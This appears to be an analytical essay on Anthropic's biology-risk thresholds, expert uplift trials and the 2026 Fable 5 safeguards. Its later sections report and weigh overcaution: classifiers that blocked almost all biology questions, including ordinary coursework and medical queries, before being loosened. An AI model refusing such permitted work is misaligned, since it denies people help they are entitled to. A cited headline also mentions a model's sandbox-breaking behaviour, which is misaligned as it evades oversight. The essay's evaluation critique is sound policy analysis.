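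The summary also describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with help from different models. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview looks better than both, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that a difference of about one failure may be noise. Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

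#### A threshold that moved

The threshold changed during this period. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that it used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. It now covers only models that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, which he calls "a strictly harder threshold to pass". He also objects that the system card described the change as a clarification, when the policy document called it a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold.

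A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. If a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to developing a novel weapon, the new wording measures the right thing and the old wording was too vague to apply. Zvi doubts that this shortage is the only important obstacle.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" without its safeguards. If that help extends to novel weapons, the model might have met the old definition. It could still fall short of the new one, because a model can save a team of specialists a lot of time without being able to replace any of them.

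#### The expert exercise

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise with two scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Zvi quotes the main results:

- 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.
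- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days. For Opus 5.5, the estimate had been 8.4.
- No report, with this model or an earlier one, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

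The first two results are opinions about what would have happened without the model. Neither comes from measuring teams that worked without it. Such opinions can be badly wrong. In METR's early study of experienced programmers, participants believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

The estimates are large enough that moderate errors wouldn't erase the effect. Fifteen eight-hour days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that participants mentioned. If the graders overestimated the time by a factor of three, the model would still have made the work 2.5 times as fast, though CB-2 isn't about speed.

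The feasibility scores are more relevant and give Anthropic's conclusion better support, but they also lack a baseline. A score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring if leading specialists would score 8 in the same time, but not if they would also score 3. The experts' low average on the Virology Capabilities Test suggests that specialists might score low here too.

A better test of whether a model can replace a scarce expert would compare teams with the expert, teams with the model, and teams with neither on a harmless problem. If the teams with the model did about as well as the teams with the expert, the threshold would be met for that type of work. Such a trial would be difficult to staff because the experts are scarce, and having only a few teams of each kind would give very uncertain estimates, but even a rough comparison would provide evidence that participants' impressions can't.

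### What result would have changed the decision

Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much higher the numbers would have had to be to lead to the opposite conclusion. He raises the same objection about Anthropic's cybersecurity threshold. Each new model does moderately better, and Anthropic judges whether that is enough to cross the threshold, which he thinks it does mostly on "vibes". He had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company made the right decision about that model but that its process "is breaking down".

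He worries that a model will cross the threshold through a series of small steps, none of which looks large enough to matter. The graders' estimate rose by a factor of about 1.8 between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which came out seven weeks apart. If it rose by the same factor with each of the next three releases, it would reach about 85 working days, yet each release could truthfully be described as a modest improvement on the last. Comparing each model with a fixed earlier one would show the total increase.

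A 2025 review of developers' safety frameworks noted that companies promise to act on "material uplift" or "significant" help without stating how much that is. Two people could agree on every test result for Opus 4 and still disagree about whether it had reached ASL-3's threshold, if one considers a doubling significant and the other doesn't. Amazon's later procedure avoids this problem by fixing a margin in advance.

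Developers still have a reasonable case for using their judgement. Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did on the Virology Capabilities Test. A total score also doesn't show why a model failed, whereas experts who read the transcripts can tell a careless slip from a fundamental misunderstanding. Some details are dangerous to publish, because a list of the exact tasks a model is useful for would help an attacker. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results for this reason, although it says it gives its outside testers the complete assessment.

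Strict rules would have produced odd results in 2025. If Anthropic had bound itself to the ratio of 2.8, it would have cleared Opus 4 on the planning trial, so using judgement made the company more cautious. If it had bound itself to the virology test, Sonnet 3.7 would already have needed ASL-3. But the same freedom let Anthropic clear Sonnet 4 with two scores in the uncertain range, and a reader who sees only the conclusions can't tell whether the company's judgement was careful or just convenient.

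A developer could leave the final decision to judgement but announce which results would start a deeper investigation or shift the burden of proof. OpenAI already does something like this with the indicative thresholds for its automated tests. For CB-2, Anthropic already has part of such a rule, its list of disqualifying weaknesses. It could add that once a model no longer shows them, Anthropic will treat the model as having reached CB-2 unless the company can give a new reason not to. Anyone could then check whether Anthropic's reasons changed from one model to the next.

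### Whether the 2025 precautions were false alarms

In the Active Site trial, published in February 2026, novices with access to Claude Opus 4 with its filters off were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than people with only the internet. This result could be read as evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI overreacted.

Neither company had claimed that its model was dangerous, so "false alarm" isn't quite the right description. Anthropic said it couldn't rule the danger out, and a later trial found no large effect, which is consistent with that statement. The trial doesn't fully rule out the danger either, because the interval around its estimate includes a doubling of novices' small chance of success.

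Suppose Anthropic had thought in May 2025 that there was a 30% chance that access to Opus 4 would double a novice's chance of success, and a 70% chance that it would have no effect. The trial's result is two to three times as likely if access has no effect as it is if access doubles success, so it would lower the 30% to between 13% and 18%. A developer that considered filters worthwhile at any probability above 10% would still want them.

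People should judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time, so even a trial that had ruled out any effect wouldn't show that Anthropic's decision was a mistake. In 2025 the evidence included better-than-expert scores on troubleshooting questions and the views of specialists who found Opus 4 different in kind from earlier models, but there was no laboratory trial. Anthropic's worry was common among informed people, since the forecasters and experts whom Parry and colleagues surveyed also expected the models to help a good deal.

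Developers who act on fairly low probabilities will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If they introduced twenty filters, each for a model with a 15% chance of having a dangerous capability, about 17 would guard against a capability the model didn't have. If nearly every precaution turned out to be needed, the developers would probably be acting too late.

For the same reason, the companies can't claim too much credit. No known attack using Opus 4 followed its release, but that would probably have been true without the classifiers too. Acting early also gave Anthropic a year of practice with classifiers before it judged that its models had reached CB-1, a benefit that didn't depend on Opus 4 being dangerous.

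In 2025, experts and developers overestimated what models' strong written answers implied about dangerous capabilities, so a similar score on a similar test should now worry them less. How much less is uncertain for the far stronger models of late 2026.

### The cost of blocking too much

The filters on Opus 4 covered a narrow range of material, but Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model to answer, so users who had chosen Fable 5 for its abilities didn't get them for those questions.

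In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries set off one of the model's safeguards for biology, cybersecurity or AI development. He called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. But he thought critics were making the wrong comparison, because the realistic alternative to a heavily filtered Fable was no Fable, and users would then have had the weaker model for all their queries instead of 5%.

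Anthropic gives much the same defence. Its classifiers couldn't yet reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, and waiting for them to improve would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It therefore added a wide safety margin, blocking many requests that were very likely harmless.

Even people find the distinction hard to draw. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks all work on dangerous substances also blocks some research that protects people from them, and an attacker can describe his project as protective research.

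In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, with advice from outside experts. In its own tests, the change reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. People could again ask about their lab results or symptoms, or get help with a biology course. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

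Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure when Fable 5.1 came out in September. The figure probably refers to the August change rather than a second one, since Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Fable 5.2 brought a further reduction in November. Biology blocks fell by about 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

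If the two biology figures are comparable, the blocks that remain are

0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

of the number at launch, a reduction of 91%. Anthropic made this change while its models were getting better at biology, which may look inconsistent. In terms of the decision rule, though, the loosening didn't require a lower probability of danger. A more precise filter imposes less of a burden on legitimate users, and if it stops as many attackers as before, it is simply a better filter.

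The number of blocked requests doesn't show whether the new filter stops as many dangerous ones as the original. Suppose the original filter blocked 1,000 requests in a day, of which five were dangerous. A new filter that blocks 150 has cut the total by 85% whether it catches all five dangerous requests or only two. To tell the difference, testers would have to send both filters requests they know are dangerous, including disguised ones, and compare how many get through.

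Anthropic says it verified in August that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful material and on research with both good and bad uses. In November it said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's. Published catch rates, with uncertainty intervals, would let outsiders judge how often "generally" is, and they could do this without revealing which requests got through.

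Vetting professional researchers may help them more than loosening restrictions further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. A verified laboratory can get help that would be risky to offer everyone. This shifts the burden to people who can't easily prove who they are, such as independent researchers and small companies in countries where Anthropic has few contacts, and to whoever has to decide which applications are genuine.
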